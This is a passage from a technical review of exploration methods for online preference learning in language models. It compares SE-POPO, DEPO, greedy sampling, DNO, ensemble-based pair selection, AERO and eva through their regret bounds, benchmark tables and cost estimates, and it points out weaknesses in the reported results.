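SE-POPO came first in each comparison, but Chen and colleagues' claim of a large margin holds only on AlpacaEval 2.0. They argue that such public benchmarks are a poor way to evaluate an algorithm, because testing and training use different judges. On the measures they prefer, SE-POPO led DPO by about one point and XPO by less than one. They do not report variation between runs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the 8-billion-parameter model also beat Llama 3 405B Instruct, which scored 39.3 per cent. This is a reason to doubt that the benchmark measures general quality.

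Both optimistic methods produced slightly longer answers than DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, which encourages longer responses by making the sampler's responses less likely. They expect the exact bonus to counteract this, but they could not test it.

A separate experiment tested the sampler alone, using iterated DPO with no bonus. After three rounds, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 91.2 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent when one response came from the reference policy. After two rounds, the results were almost identical, at 87.0 and 86.8. This fits the theory, since the reference policy should become a less useful opponent as the current policy improves. The paper's table of average rewards probably swaps the two third-round values by mistake, because their order contradicts what the text and main results imply.

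### Optimism about one comparison, labels about another

In September 2025, Gen Li and Yuling Yan made a related criticism in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. In their analysis, an optimistic bonus rewards uncertainty about how a response compares with one from the calibration policy. A new label reduces that uncertainty only if the judge makes a relevant comparison, and neither VPO nor XPO always collects one.

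Their example against VPO has three responses. $A_0$ scores 1, $A_1$ and $A_2$ both score 0, and the reference policy generates each with equal probability. In the simplest case, the calibration policy always generates $A_0$. If the first pair doesn't contain $A_0$ (probability 4/9), the labels give no information about how $A_0$ compares with the others. The optimistic reward model then rates at least one of the others far above $A_0$. The next policy almost never generates $A_0$, so the judge keeps comparing $A_1$ with $A_2$, and those labels cannot correct the mistake.

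Li and Yan prove that, in one example, VPO has at least a 16 per cent chance of staying at least half a point below the best policy from the second round until about round $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest score allowed. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about round 11,000. The optimism itself causes this by driving the best response out of the data. Poor initial coverage is not the cause, because the reference policy writes the best response a third of the time.

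Drawing the second response from the calibration policy would fix this example, and Li and Yan describe XPO and SELM as doing so with the reference policy. That choice can fail in their second example, where the reference policy nearly always writes a response that scores 0, while two rare responses score $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max} - 2$. Both rare responses win almost every comparison with the common one, so the labels do not separate them. Chen and colleagues identified this problem, and Li and Yan prove that it can make the algorithm fail for about $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}}$ rounds, or 1,500 when $r_{\max} = 8$, if the rare responses are rare enough. However, the proven loss is small, at least 0.01 points with a probability of at least 1/64.

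Li and Yan instead use the latest policy, $\pi_t$, as the calibration policy for the next update, so the new policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, favours responses that might be better than those of $\pi_t$. The judge then compares one response from each policy, which is the comparison to which the optimism bonus applied. The opponent also improves every round, which avoids the uninformative wins in the second example. In practice, this would be self-play between consecutive checkpoints, with the bonus used to train the newer one.

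The regret over $T$ rounds is at most proportional to

$$\tau + \kappa^\beta\, T^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}$$

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses, $r_{\max}$ and $\log T$. The constants $\kappa$ and $\tau$ describe how far the reference policy disagrees with human preferences. The exponent on $T$ is 0.5 when $\beta = 0$, 0.52 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.67 when $\beta = 1$. Regret therefore grows slightly faster with $T$ than the $\sqrt{T}$ of earlier bounds, in exchange for removing the exponential factors. Li and Yan conjecture that some such trade is unavoidable.

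Disagreement with the reference policy matters little when the KL penalty is weak. If $\kappa$ is a million, $\kappa^\beta$ is a million with $\beta = 1$ but only about 4 with $\beta = 0.1$. Unlike SE-POPO's guarantee, the bound allows $\beta$ to stay fixed. But it covers only a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and it grows with the length of that list. A language model can write far too many responses for the bound to be useful, and the paper reports no experiments.

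### DEPO: a bonus from past comparisons

None of these bonuses directly records which comparisons judges have already made. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in May 2026, argues that this matters when labels are sparse. A policy may drop a promising kind of response after a few unlucky losses and then rarely generate it again, so the mistake can go uncorrected for many rounds.

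The paper's method, DEPO, returns to the matrix $V_t$ of feature differences from past comparisons. The features come from the reference model. The program averages the model's final internal vectors over the words of a response and compresses the result to 512 numbers. If $\psi$ is the difference between two responses' features, the uncertainty about the pair is

$$b_t = \gamma_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi}$$

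Xiong and colleagues used this measure to choose an enhancer. DEPO instead adds it to the estimated score gap inside SE-POPO's bonus, so a response gets a larger bonus if few past comparisons resemble its pairing with the sampler's response.

The practical version of DEPO is much weaker than this description suggests. To avoid generating new responses during training, it applies the bonus only to pairs already in the data. The uncertainty of such a pair is a fixed number, so it affects only how strongly the pair's bonus term influences the policy. With the recommended settings, $b_t$ is typically about 0.02, which, by the properties of the logistic function, changes that influence by at most 2 per cent. The printed formula also makes the sampler's past responses more likely, whereas the practical bonus in SE-POPO makes them less likely. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may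 be a misprint.

The theory has a similar gap. Without further assumptions, DEPO's regret in lost preferences grows as $d\sqrt{T}$ times a factor exponential in the size of the reward weights, the kind of dependence that SE-POPO removed. The paper gives a second bound, proportional to $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, for data that vary by at least $\gamma$ in every direction. But it also assumes that no feature difference is longer than 1, so $\gamma$ is at most $1/d$. The second bound equals the first when $\gamma = 1/d$ and is worse for any smaller $\gamma$.

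The experiments used the same starting model, prompts and judge as SE-POPO's. After three rounds, DEPO had the best score on most of the benchmarks:

| Method | Familiar prompts | AlpacaEval prompts, training judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO | 72.5% | 91.2% | 36.1% | 8.29 | 77.4% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 91.6% | 38.2% | 8.21 | 78.4% |
| SE-POPO | 73.2% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 8.38 | 77.6% |
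| DEPO | 74.1% | 92.8% | 41.6% | 8.45 | 78.4% |

DEPO beat SE-POPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, with reported margins of 0.6 and 0.7 points on the two scores. The rival methods' average rewards in the first two rounds exactly match the figures published by Chen and colleagues, so the researchers may have reused those results instead of rerunning the methods.

In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write programs, with test results as the judge, which removes the risk of rewarding a learned judge's quirks. On problems of medium difficulty, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 3.8 per cent to 14.5 with DPO, 15.2 with XPO and 18.8 with DEPO, so most of the gain came from online training itself. On hard problems, DPO scored 8.7 per cent, XPO 9.4 and DEPO 9.7.

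The win rate on familiar prompts depended on the weight of the exploration term. It was 74.1 per cent at the recommended weight and 72.2 per cent at a tenth of that. At twice the recommended weight, it was 72.4 per cent, which was no better than DPO.

Unlike most research on exploration, the DEPO study also measures how varied the pairs are. It reports that the effective dimension of the feature differences was 81 per cent of the maximum for DEPO, 77 for SE-POPO, 75 for XPO and 73 for DPO. It also reports that ten directions held 59 per cent of the variation in DEPO's pairs and 69 per cent in DPO's. Both measures rank DEPO first, but the two sets of results cannot both be right as the paper defines the measures. If ten directions hold 59 per cent of the variation, the effective dimension is at most 29, or 6 per cent of the maximum of 512. The evidence that DEPO collected more varied comparisons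 is therefore unreliable until someone resolves the discrepancy.

### Two current samples or a mixed pair?

The researchers then varied DEPO's sampler. One version drew both responses from the current policy. The other paired a response from the previous round's policy with one from the reference policy.

| Source of the pair | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy and current policy | 88.6% | 92.5% |
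| Previous policy and reference policy | 87.8% | 91.7% |

Pairs of two current samples beat mixed pairs by 0.8 points in both rounds. The paper attributes this to mixed pairs often being too easy to judge, as the Bradley–Terry calculation predicts. But the mixed version also replaced the current policy with an older one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference policy. The paper reports a much larger gap in average reward, but the mixed pair's values, −4.09 and −2.63, also appear in Chen and colleagues' sampler test as results for iterated DPO, so it is unclear whether they come from a DEPO run.

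Chen and colleagues' own test better isolates the effect of the second sampler, and it also favours two samples from the current policy in the third round. Nash-MD's summarisation experiment gave a similar result, with a policy trained only against the reference policy losing heavily to one trained by self-play. These results come from short runs in which the current policy presumably still wrote varied responses. They don't cover a policy that writes padded 600-word answers 99 per cent of the time. Only 2 per cent of pairs sampled from that policy would include the short alternative, so a mixed pair would be the better choice even if each label were easy to predict.

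## Is deliberate exploration worth its cost?

Deliberate exploration takes computing time and uses some labels on responses that turn out to be poor. It is worthwhile only if a policy that follows its current estimates would learn much more slowly. Some recent theory suggests that such a policy learns almost as fast, because the KL penalty already makes it vary its responses. Experiments on choosing pairs deliberately suggest a larger benefit, with a claimed tenfold saving in labels in the largest experiment.

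### Greedy sampling

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm with no exploration bonus. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. The algorithm then fits a reward or preference model to all the labels so far and treats it as correct. The next policy is the best policy for the fitted reward model, or the equilibrium policy for the fitted preference model. "Greedy" refers only to how the algorithm chooses this policy, which still samples its responses at random.

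After $T$ rounds, the regret is at most proportional to

$$e^{1/\beta}\; d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate models, $d$ measures how often a new comparison can surprise a model that fits the earlier ones, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The best earlier result for general preferences implied a bound that grows with $\sqrt{T}$. In terms of labels, cutting the error from 10 to 1 per cent takes ten times as many comparisons under the new bound and a hundred times as many under the old one.

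The proof assumes that the candidate models include the true preferences, and that in every round the algorithm finds the best-fitting model and solves the resulting game exactly. All payoffs must also lie between 0 and 1. Win rates always do, but this is a strong restriction on Bradley–Terry scores, because the best possible response would then beat the worst only 73 per cent of the time.

### Why the penalty does some of the exploring

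The best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by $e^{f/\beta}$, where $f$ is a score or win rate between 0 and 1, and then rescales them. No response can therefore become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy, or about 2.7 times when $\beta = 1$. In that case, a style that the best policy uses half the time must make up at least 18 per cent of the reference policy's responses, so ordinary sampling soon finds it.

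The limit also helps prevent a few wrong early labels from eliminating a style. Suppose the reference policy uses a style 1 per cent of the time, and the first few labels wrongly suggest that it is the worst possible. With $\beta = 1$, the next policy still uses it 0.37 per cent of the time, so later labels can correct the mistake. A policy trained without the penalty could drop the style completely.

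The penalty also reduces the loss from mistaken score estimates. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, and A's true score is 0.1 points higher, but we estimate from the labels so far that B's is 0.1 points higher. Without a penalty, the policy always writes B and loses 0.1 points. With $\beta = 1$, it writes B 52.5 per cent of the time instead of the optimal 47.5 per cent, and loses only 0.005 points. Halving both gaps would halve the loss without a penalty and quarter the loss with one.

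With a penalty, the loss depends on the square of the estimation error. The squared error shrinks roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ comparisons, which adds up to about $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. The error itself shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{t}$, which adds up to about $2\sqrt{T}$.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that the squared-error property isn't specific to the KL penalty. They prove it for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards in every direction. Some of these penalties let a policy drop responses altogether, so the curvature helps even where the penalty doesn't guarantee randomness. Their preference model uses features of each response and can represent circular preferences. The regret of greedy sampling is at most proportional to the smaller of

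$$\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\beta\, C_{\min}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d^2\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $C_{\min}$ comes from an assumption about how well the available responses cover those features.

With 100 features, $d^4$ is 100 million. For such cases, Lee and colleagues analyse a different algorithm, explore-then-commit, which collects comparisons for a fixed period before following its estimates. Its bound grows with $\sqrt{T}$ but has no explicit factor of $d$. A period of deliberate exploration is therefore the better choice when there are many features and they are well covered, even in a paper that supports greedy sampling.

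### Do the exponential lower bounds contradict this?

Xie and colleagues, and later Nan and colleagues, constructed cases in which passive exploration takes time exponential in $1/\beta$. The regret bound for greedy sampling does not rule out the same problem, because it contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. That bound describes how regret grows with the number of rounds when $\beta$ is fixed, while the lower bounds from the constructed cases describe what happens as $\beta$ shrinks.

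In Nan and colleagues' counterexample, the reference policy nearly always writes response B and only extremely rarely writes A, which is much better. Greedy sampling starts by drawing both responses in each pair from the reference policy, so almost every pair compares B with itself. If the fitted model treats untested responses as evenly matched, the policy doesn't change, and greedy sampling takes as long as INPO to get its first useful pair.

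| $\beta$ | Average wait for a useful pair | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37 pairs | 490 million |
| 0.025 | 5,500 pairs | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 0.01 | 18 billion pairs | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |

Each wasted round loses at most half a point of win rate, so the total loss stays well within the bound even for the longest wait. The bound is correct, but it gives no useful guarantee at these values of $\beta$.

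How much the theory supports greedy sampling therefore depends on the strength of the penalty. Ignoring all other factors, greedy sampling's bound of $e^{1/\beta}\log T$ falls below the $\sqrt{T}$ bound of a method such as ENPO after about 200 rounds with $\beta = 1$, but only after about 340 billion with $\beta = 0.1$, the top of the usual range for $\beta$. These are upper bounds, so greedy sampling may do far better in practice. Wu and colleagues ask whether the exponential factor is necessary.

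In the version for fixed data, the guarantee for general preferences requires about 95,000 comparisons with $\beta = 1$ and 2.3 billion with $\beta = 0.5$. These figures must still be multiplied by terms for coverage, the number of candidate models and the permitted error.

Lee and colleagues' bound grows only in proportion to $1/\beta$, which looks much better when the penalty is weak. But it assumes feature coverage, and so assumes at least some of the variety that takes an exponential factor to obtain in the other theorem.

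Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with six possible responses. Greedy sampling learned at almost the same rate as several optimistic methods, with slightly higher total regret. All the simulations used $\beta = 1$, where the exponential factor is only 2.7, so they didn't test the weak penalties that make exploration difficult.

### Two samplers for two jobs

The theory of greedy sampling draws the second response from the reference policy, but in SE-POPO's and DEPO's experiments, drawing both responses from the current policy worked better. Part of this disagreement comes from treating two different jobs as one.

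Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Nash Optimization* that a Bradley–Terry reward model should be fit to responses from two distinct distributions. For their own method's policy update, they prefer two distributions close to the current policy. A reward model has to predict how the current policy compares with policies that training may reach later, while Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) only has to take the next step, using the same exponential update as SPO and SPPO.

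DNO trains a new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ to match the result of that update, $\pi^*_{t+1}$, using pairs from any two samplers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. If $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the target's probability for a response and the new policy's, the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to

$$C_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi^*_{t+1},\; y_2 \sim \pi_{t+1}}\big[(h(y_1)-h(y_2))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \mu_1,\; y_2 \sim \mu_2}\big[(h(y_1)-h(y_2))^2\big]}$$

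The coefficient is small when the training pairs reveal errors on responses that the target and new policies generate. If the step is small, these responses are close to those the current policy generates.

However, the formula gives only a mild reason to take both responses from the current policy. If the first response comes from the current policy and the step is small, the numerator is about twice the variance of $h$ under that policy, and the denominator is at least that variance wherever the second response comes from. An unusual second sampler can therefore at most double the number of pairs needed, and it can also reduce that number. In the example where the current policy writes 600 words 99 per cent of the time, a reference policy that does so 1 per cent of the time would cut the coefficient from about 1 to 0.02.

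A more practical reason is that responses from the current policy can serve as both candidates and opponents. DNO requires an estimate of how often each response beats the current policy, which can come from comparing it with the other samples for the same prompt. The analysis also assumes that win rates are known. When a judge gives only one verdict per pair, a lopsided pair provides little information. The work on SE-POPO raised the same objection to using a weak reference policy.

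Rosset and colleagues tested a version that collects several responses to each prompt from the current policy and one from GPT-4. GPT-4 then ranks them all, and the program keeps only pairs with a large margin between them. This raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7 to 33 per cent. The main reason to explore is to learn a judge's preferences from a limited number of labels, but this method didn't have to do that because GPT-4 was available to judge any response.

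Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the choice of sampler affects how fast DPO converges even with exact gradients, which remove random variation between samples. With uniform sampling, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, as in 0.1, 0.05, 0.025. With their online sampler it shrinks quadratically, as in 0.1, 0.01, 0.0001. This result concerns the number of updates and does not directly establish how many labels are needed. Their practical version mixes logits, the numbers a model uses to calculate the probability of each next token. They report that it beats ordinary DPO by more than 7.4 per cent on the Safe-RLHF dataset.

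### Choosing pairs by disagreement

The best experimental evidence for exploration comes from methods that sample many responses from the current policy and use an ensemble of reward models to choose which two the judge compares. These methods do not change the policy's loss.

Double Thompson sampling is one selection rule. It picks a reward model at random from the ensemble and takes the response that model rates highest, then does the same with a second random pick. If both responses are the same, it draws again. If six of ten reward models rate A highest and four rate B highest, the first two draws produce the pair A and B 48 per cent of the time. A response that no reward model rates highest never reaches the judge, so the rule doesn't waste labels on gibberish that every model scores low.

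Dwaracherla and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2024. According to Asghari and colleagues, the study found that exploration guided by uncertainty can significantly improve reward models. But the language model stayed fixed, so the study couldn't show what happens when the policy is trained on the results and then generates different candidates.

Asghari and colleagues update both models and use a different rule for choosing pairs. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model writes 16 responses, which can form 120 pairs. Each of 100 ensemble members predicts the chance that one response in a pair beats the other, and the pair whose predictions have the greatest variance goes to the judge.

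Using the variance of probabilities rather than of scores also keeps most gibberish from reaching the judge. Suppose half the members score A 1 point above B and the other half score B 1 point above A. All agree that a third response, G, is nonsense, but half score it 5 points below A and the other half 11.

| Pair | Variance of the score gap | Predicted chance that A wins | Variance of that chance |
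|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 73% or 27% | 0.053 |
| A and G | 9 | 99.3% or 99.998% | 0.00001 |

With a rule based on probabilities rather than score gaps, the judge would compare the two real candidates instead of evaluating the nonsense.

Training 100 separate reward models of this size would take a lot of compute, so the members share almost all their parameters. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks to a common estimate. One network is trained on the labels, while the other stays fixed at its random starting values, which helps keep the members' estimates different where there are few labels. Together, these networks add well under 5 per cent to the number of parameters.

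In one example, the policy wrote several answers when asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Asghari and colleagues chose these pairs using the ensemble before it had been trained on any labels. At that stage its members differ only through random networks, so the choice probably reflects how differently the shared model represents the responses, not what earlier labels had left uncertain.

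The method also uses different pairs for the two jobs that DNO's analysis separates. The judge compares the most uncertain pair of responses to train the reward model. The policy trains on that pair and on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. It then trains on a further batch of prompts that the judge doesn't label.

A selection rule can only choose from responses the policy writes. If an excellent style appears once in 100,000 responses, drawing 16 responses per prompt instead of two would produce it about 32 times in 200,000 prompts instead of four, and a good rule would send many of those to the judge. But in Nan and colleagues' counterexample, with $\beta = 0.01$, the response needed is so rare that it would take billions of prompts to appear even with 16 draws per prompt.

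### What the tenfold saving measures

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. This gain combines the effects of several improvements, including fresh responses, continuous updates, choosing pairs by uncertainty, and what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, a small constant added to every reward signal. Without the nudge, performance collapsed partway through online training. Lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse but also limited how well the policy could do.

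The comparison with Asghari and colleagues' own online version is a better test of exploration, because that version also uses the nudge but chooses the judge's pair of responses at random. The version that uses uncertainty to choose the pair learned faster. Asghari and colleagues show this in a graph but don't quantify it, so it is unclear how much of the tenfold saving comes from exploration. They say earlier work on active exploration reported savings of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

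They also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF. The projection extends two fitted curves, and for offline RLHF it reaches 5,000 times the size of the largest dataset they tested. A small error in the estimate of how fast the offline curve flattens could change the billion-label figure enormously.

### AERO: which prompts need a judge?

The methods above ask the judge about every prompt. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, ask the judge only about prompts on which their reward models disagree. The policy writes 20 responses, and each of 20 reward models votes for its favourite. If $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$, the disagreement is the vote entropy:

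$$VE(x) = -\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j$$

The entropy of the vote is 0 when it is unanimous and 0.69 when it splits evenly between two responses. In each batch of 128 prompts, a method from image processing finds the cut-off that best separates high values from low ones. Prompts above the cut-off go to the judge. For the rest, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. Only the policy trains on these labels, so the reward models don't train on their own mistakes.

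AERO also tries to separate pairs that the reward models haven't yet learned to rank from pairs that are inherently ambiguous. It calculates the entropy of each model's prediction and drops the pair if the average across models is above 0.6. A single model's entropy reaches that level when it gives the first response between a 29 and a 71 per cent chance of winning.

| Predictions that the first response wins | Average prediction | Mean entropy | Decision |
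|---|---|---|---|
| Half the members say 95%, half say 5% | 50% | 0.20 | Keep |
| All members say 50% | 50% | 0.69 | Drop |
| Half the members say 65%, half say 35% | 50% | 0.65 | Drop |

The first two rows show why the average prediction isn't enough. In the first, a label would show which half of the ensemble is right. In the second, every member predicts an even contest, so another label would change their predictions little. The third row shows the filter's weakness. AERO drops the pair because every member predicts a close contest, even though they disagree about which response is better. Two strong answers of nearly equal quality will often produce this pattern, and training eventually needs to tell such answers apart.

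For prompts that go to the judge, AERO picks one response by Thompson sampling. The second, according to the paper's algorithm, is the response whose score gap from the first has the greatest variance. In the earlier example, that rule would choose the nonsense response G. Drawing all candidates from the current policy makes such a choice less likely, but the filter would not catch it because the filter only removes close contests.

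The experiments used three starting models. The table gives length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training, with the number of judge labels in brackets. SEA, a 2024 method, also combines an ensemble with Thompson sampling, and COPO, from 2025, extends DPO with a bonus for unfamiliar responses.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 12.9 (64,000) | 8.8 (64,000) | 40.5 (38,400) |
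| COPO | 12.5 (64,000) | 11.1 (64,000) | 38.9 (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2 (45,300) | 11.5 (45,300) | 44.4 (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3 (31,500) | 11.7 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO used at most about half as many labels as online DPO and scored higher on every model. Its lead over SEA is clear only for Qwen, because the results for the small Llama model are within the margin of error and the largest model had only one run per method. COPO did worse than plain DPO on two of the three models, although Singhal and colleagues had to adapt it to their setting.

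A control experiment sent the judge the same share of prompts as AERO did but chose them at random, leaving everything else unchanged. Averaged over three runs, AERO did better at every number of labels the two had in common, so part of its benefit came from which prompts the judge saw.

The number of judge labels seems to have mattered much less. In single runs that sent a fixed share of prompts to the judge, a 15 per cent share used 10,400 labels and gave a win rate of 66.2 per cent over the starting model, while a 65 per cent share used 39,800 labels and gave 66.8 per cent. AERO's own cut-off used about 27,000 labels and gave between 63.8 and 64.6 per cent. If a quarter of the labels does almost as well, much of the saving may come from the task needing few labels. A method that trains on its own labels between requests to the judge will then look efficient because it makes more updates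 per judge label.

Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of those extra labels against the judge and found that 76.4 per cent agreed, so almost a quarter of the pairs the ensemble was most confident about had the wrong winner.

### The price of a saved label

The same study gives enough detail to compare labels with computing time. These are totals for three runs with the smaller Llama model.

| Method | Responses generated | Labels from the judge | GPU-hours |
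|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 384,000 | 192,000 | 67 |
| COPO | 576,000 | 192,000 | 100 |
| SEA | 3,840,000 | 135,900 | 170 |
| AERO | 3,840,000 | 81,800 | 160 |

AERO used about 110,000 fewer labels than online DPO and 93 more GPU-hours, saving about 1,200 labels for each extra hour. If a GPU-hour cost $2, each saved label would cost less than a fifth of a cent. A human label would cost 25 cents if each comparison took a minute and the judge earned $15 an hour, so with human judges the extra computation would be well worth its cost. A larger policy would take longer to write 20 responses, but the extra computing cost could rise a hundredfold and still be lower than the cost of the labels.

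With an automatic judge, however, labelling everything would have taken less computing than using AERO. AERO saves 1,200 labels per GPU-hour, or one label for about every three seconds of computing. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, like the judge in this experiment, can normally score two responses in much less time.

However, the extra computing does more than save labels. At equal computing time, online DPO led at first, but AERO overtook it after about 12 GPU-hours per run. The judge used for this comparison also supplied the training labels.

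None of this settles whether it is worth training a separate explorer like ENPO's, which costs more than picking from a pool.

### Simulated judges and real people

In nearly all of these language-model experiments, a model stood in for the human judge. This makes large comparisons affordable, but it also favours exploration, because a method that learns a judge's preferences faster will learn the judge's mistakes faster too. If the same judge then scores the final policy, learning those mistakes raises the score.

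Asghari and colleagues label and evaluate with the same simulator and report no outside benchmark. Singhal and colleagues also use one reward model for both, but they check the results against AlpacaEval. The reward model and AlpacaEval ranked the four methods in broadly similar order at each of three stages for each of three models, with rank correlations between 0.4 and 1. With only four methods, a random order would produce a correlation of 0.4 or higher more than a third of the time, so each correlation alone is weak evidence. The nine together are more convincing because all are positive, although the three stages of a run aren't independent.

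Results on Arena-Hard, another outside test, were less encouraging. With a correction for length and formatting, the Llama 3 8B model scored 17.0 per cent before training, 17.2 after AERO and 17.7 after online DPO. SEA and COPO scored below the starting model. On AlpacaEval, AERO had raised the same model's score from 29.7 to 44.4 per cent. DNO has a related problem, because GPT-4 ranked its training responses and a version of GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval.

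Longer answers may account for some of the gains from other methods such as XPO and SE-POPO. They are less likely to explain the gains from AERO, whose answers were shorter than DPO's for both Llama models and about 8 per cent longer for Qwen. Asghari and colleagues don't report average lengths.

Simulated judges are also more consistent than people. In AERO's experiments, the judge always preferred the response with the higher score, so no pairs were inherently ambiguous. Switching off the filter for such pairs made little difference. Asghari and colleagues' simulator is more realistic because it was trained on human feedback and samples winners from the Bradley–Terry model. But it still gives each response a single score, so its preferences are never circular.

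People may also find the selected pairs harder to judge. Exploration selects comparisons that the reward models can't predict, and some of these, such as two long proofs with different errors, will be difficult for people too. If the selected pairs took twice as long to judge as random ones, a tenfold saving in labels would be a fivefold saving in working time. If people also made more mistakes on them, the saving would be smaller still. Measuring this would require people to label both kinds of pair during training, and other people to judge the resulting policies.

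## What changes when one player writes the prompts?

The methods described so far take their prompts from a fixed collection and vary only the responses. In asymmetric self-play, one player writes the prompts and the other answers them. In an early version from 2017, an agent called Alice proposed a task and an agent called Bob had to carry it out. With language models, the aim is to keep supplying useful prompts after the responder has learned what it can from a fixed collection.

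The judge still compares two answers to the same prompt, so a new prompt adds to the preference data only through the answers it produces. The data therefore depends heavily on which prompts earn the prompt writer a reward.

### eva: rewriting the prompts that divide the responses

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, call the players the creator and the solver. In their method, eva, the creator looks for prompts with high regret, meaning that the solver's usual response scores far below the best possible one. Nobody knows the best possible response, so eva samples several responses $y_i$ to each prompt and uses the gap between their rewards:

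$$\text{info}(x) = \max_i r(x,y_i) - \min_i r(x,y_i)$$

This method chooses prompts by their reward margin, which earlier selection rules used to choose pairs. A version that updates after every small batch calculates the margin using the average reward instead of the lowest.

In each round, the solver answers the existing prompts and a reward model scores the answers. The program then samples prompts with probability proportional to their gaps. A language model makes the sampled prompts more demanding or turns them into related new ones. The solver answers the new prompts, and the best and worst responses to each form a pair for DPO or a similar method.

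The following invented example shows three prompts with five responses each.

| Prompt | Rewards | Best minus worst | Chance of selection | Best minus average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.2 | 4% |
| Out of reach | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.8 | 16% |
| Within reach | 2, 3, 3, 4, 8 | 6 | 75% | 4 | 80% |

Both versions favour the prompt the solver sometimes answers well. But the estimate can only reflect responses the solver actually writes. If one response in 100,000 is excellent and the rest are equally poor, five samples will almost always show no gap, even though the true regret is large.

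The gap is also useful only if the reward model is right. A prompt that drew both the padded 600-word answer and the good 60-word one from the earlier example would have a gap of 27. The creator would probably write more prompts like it, and the solver would learn to pad its answers. Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as fixed and correct, so eva has no step to catch the error.

### Are the rewritten prompts better than new human ones?

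Ye and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on prompts from UltraFeedback. After a first round on 10,000 prompts, they ran a second round on either rewritten versions of those prompts or new human prompts. They tested four training methods, including ORPO, which, like SimPO, needs no reference policy. The table shows win rates (%) on Arena-Hard.

| Training method | After round 1 | Round 2 with eva | Round 2 with new human prompts |
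|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |

The headline gain of 8.5 points with DPO comes mostly from adding a second round of training, since new human prompts gave almost the same result. Eva's advantage over human prompts was clear only with SimPO and, to a lesser extent, ORPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with length correction, DPO did slightly better with the human prompts (55.7 against 55.4 per cent). Eva does show that rewriting old prompts can replace collecting new ones. In the version that updates after every batch, the RLOO algorithm rose from 52.6 to 62.4 per cent on Arena-Hard, comparable to ordinary training with up to six times as many human prompts.

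Other runs separate the choice of prompts from the rewriting. All of them continue from the DPO model that scored 51.6.

| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Old prompts with large gaps, not rewritten | 55.3 |
| Rewritten prompts, chosen without regard to the gap | 57.5 |
| Rewritten prompts, favouring small gaps | 52.3 |
| Rewritten prompts, favouring a high variance of rewards | 54.8 |
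| Rewritten prompts, favouring large gaps (eva) | 60.1 |

With the same selection rule, rewriting the prompts added 4.8 points. With the same kind of rewriting, choosing prompts by the gap added 2.6 points. Choosing by variance did worse than ignoring the rewards altogether, which is puzzling because variance also measures how widely the rewards spread. The extra weight variance gives to the largest spreads by squaring differences is unlikely to be the cause, since always taking the prompts with the largest gaps scored 59.5. Some of these differences in score may therefore be due to chance.

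eva's score doesn't reward a prompt for differing from the others, so the creator could keep returning to one subject if it always produced the largest gaps. Drawing prompts at random, instead of always taking the top ones, makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. Ye and colleagues leave diversity bonuses to future work, along with training the creator, which in eva only follows a procedure for selecting and rewriting prompts.

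### A prompt writer that looks for failures

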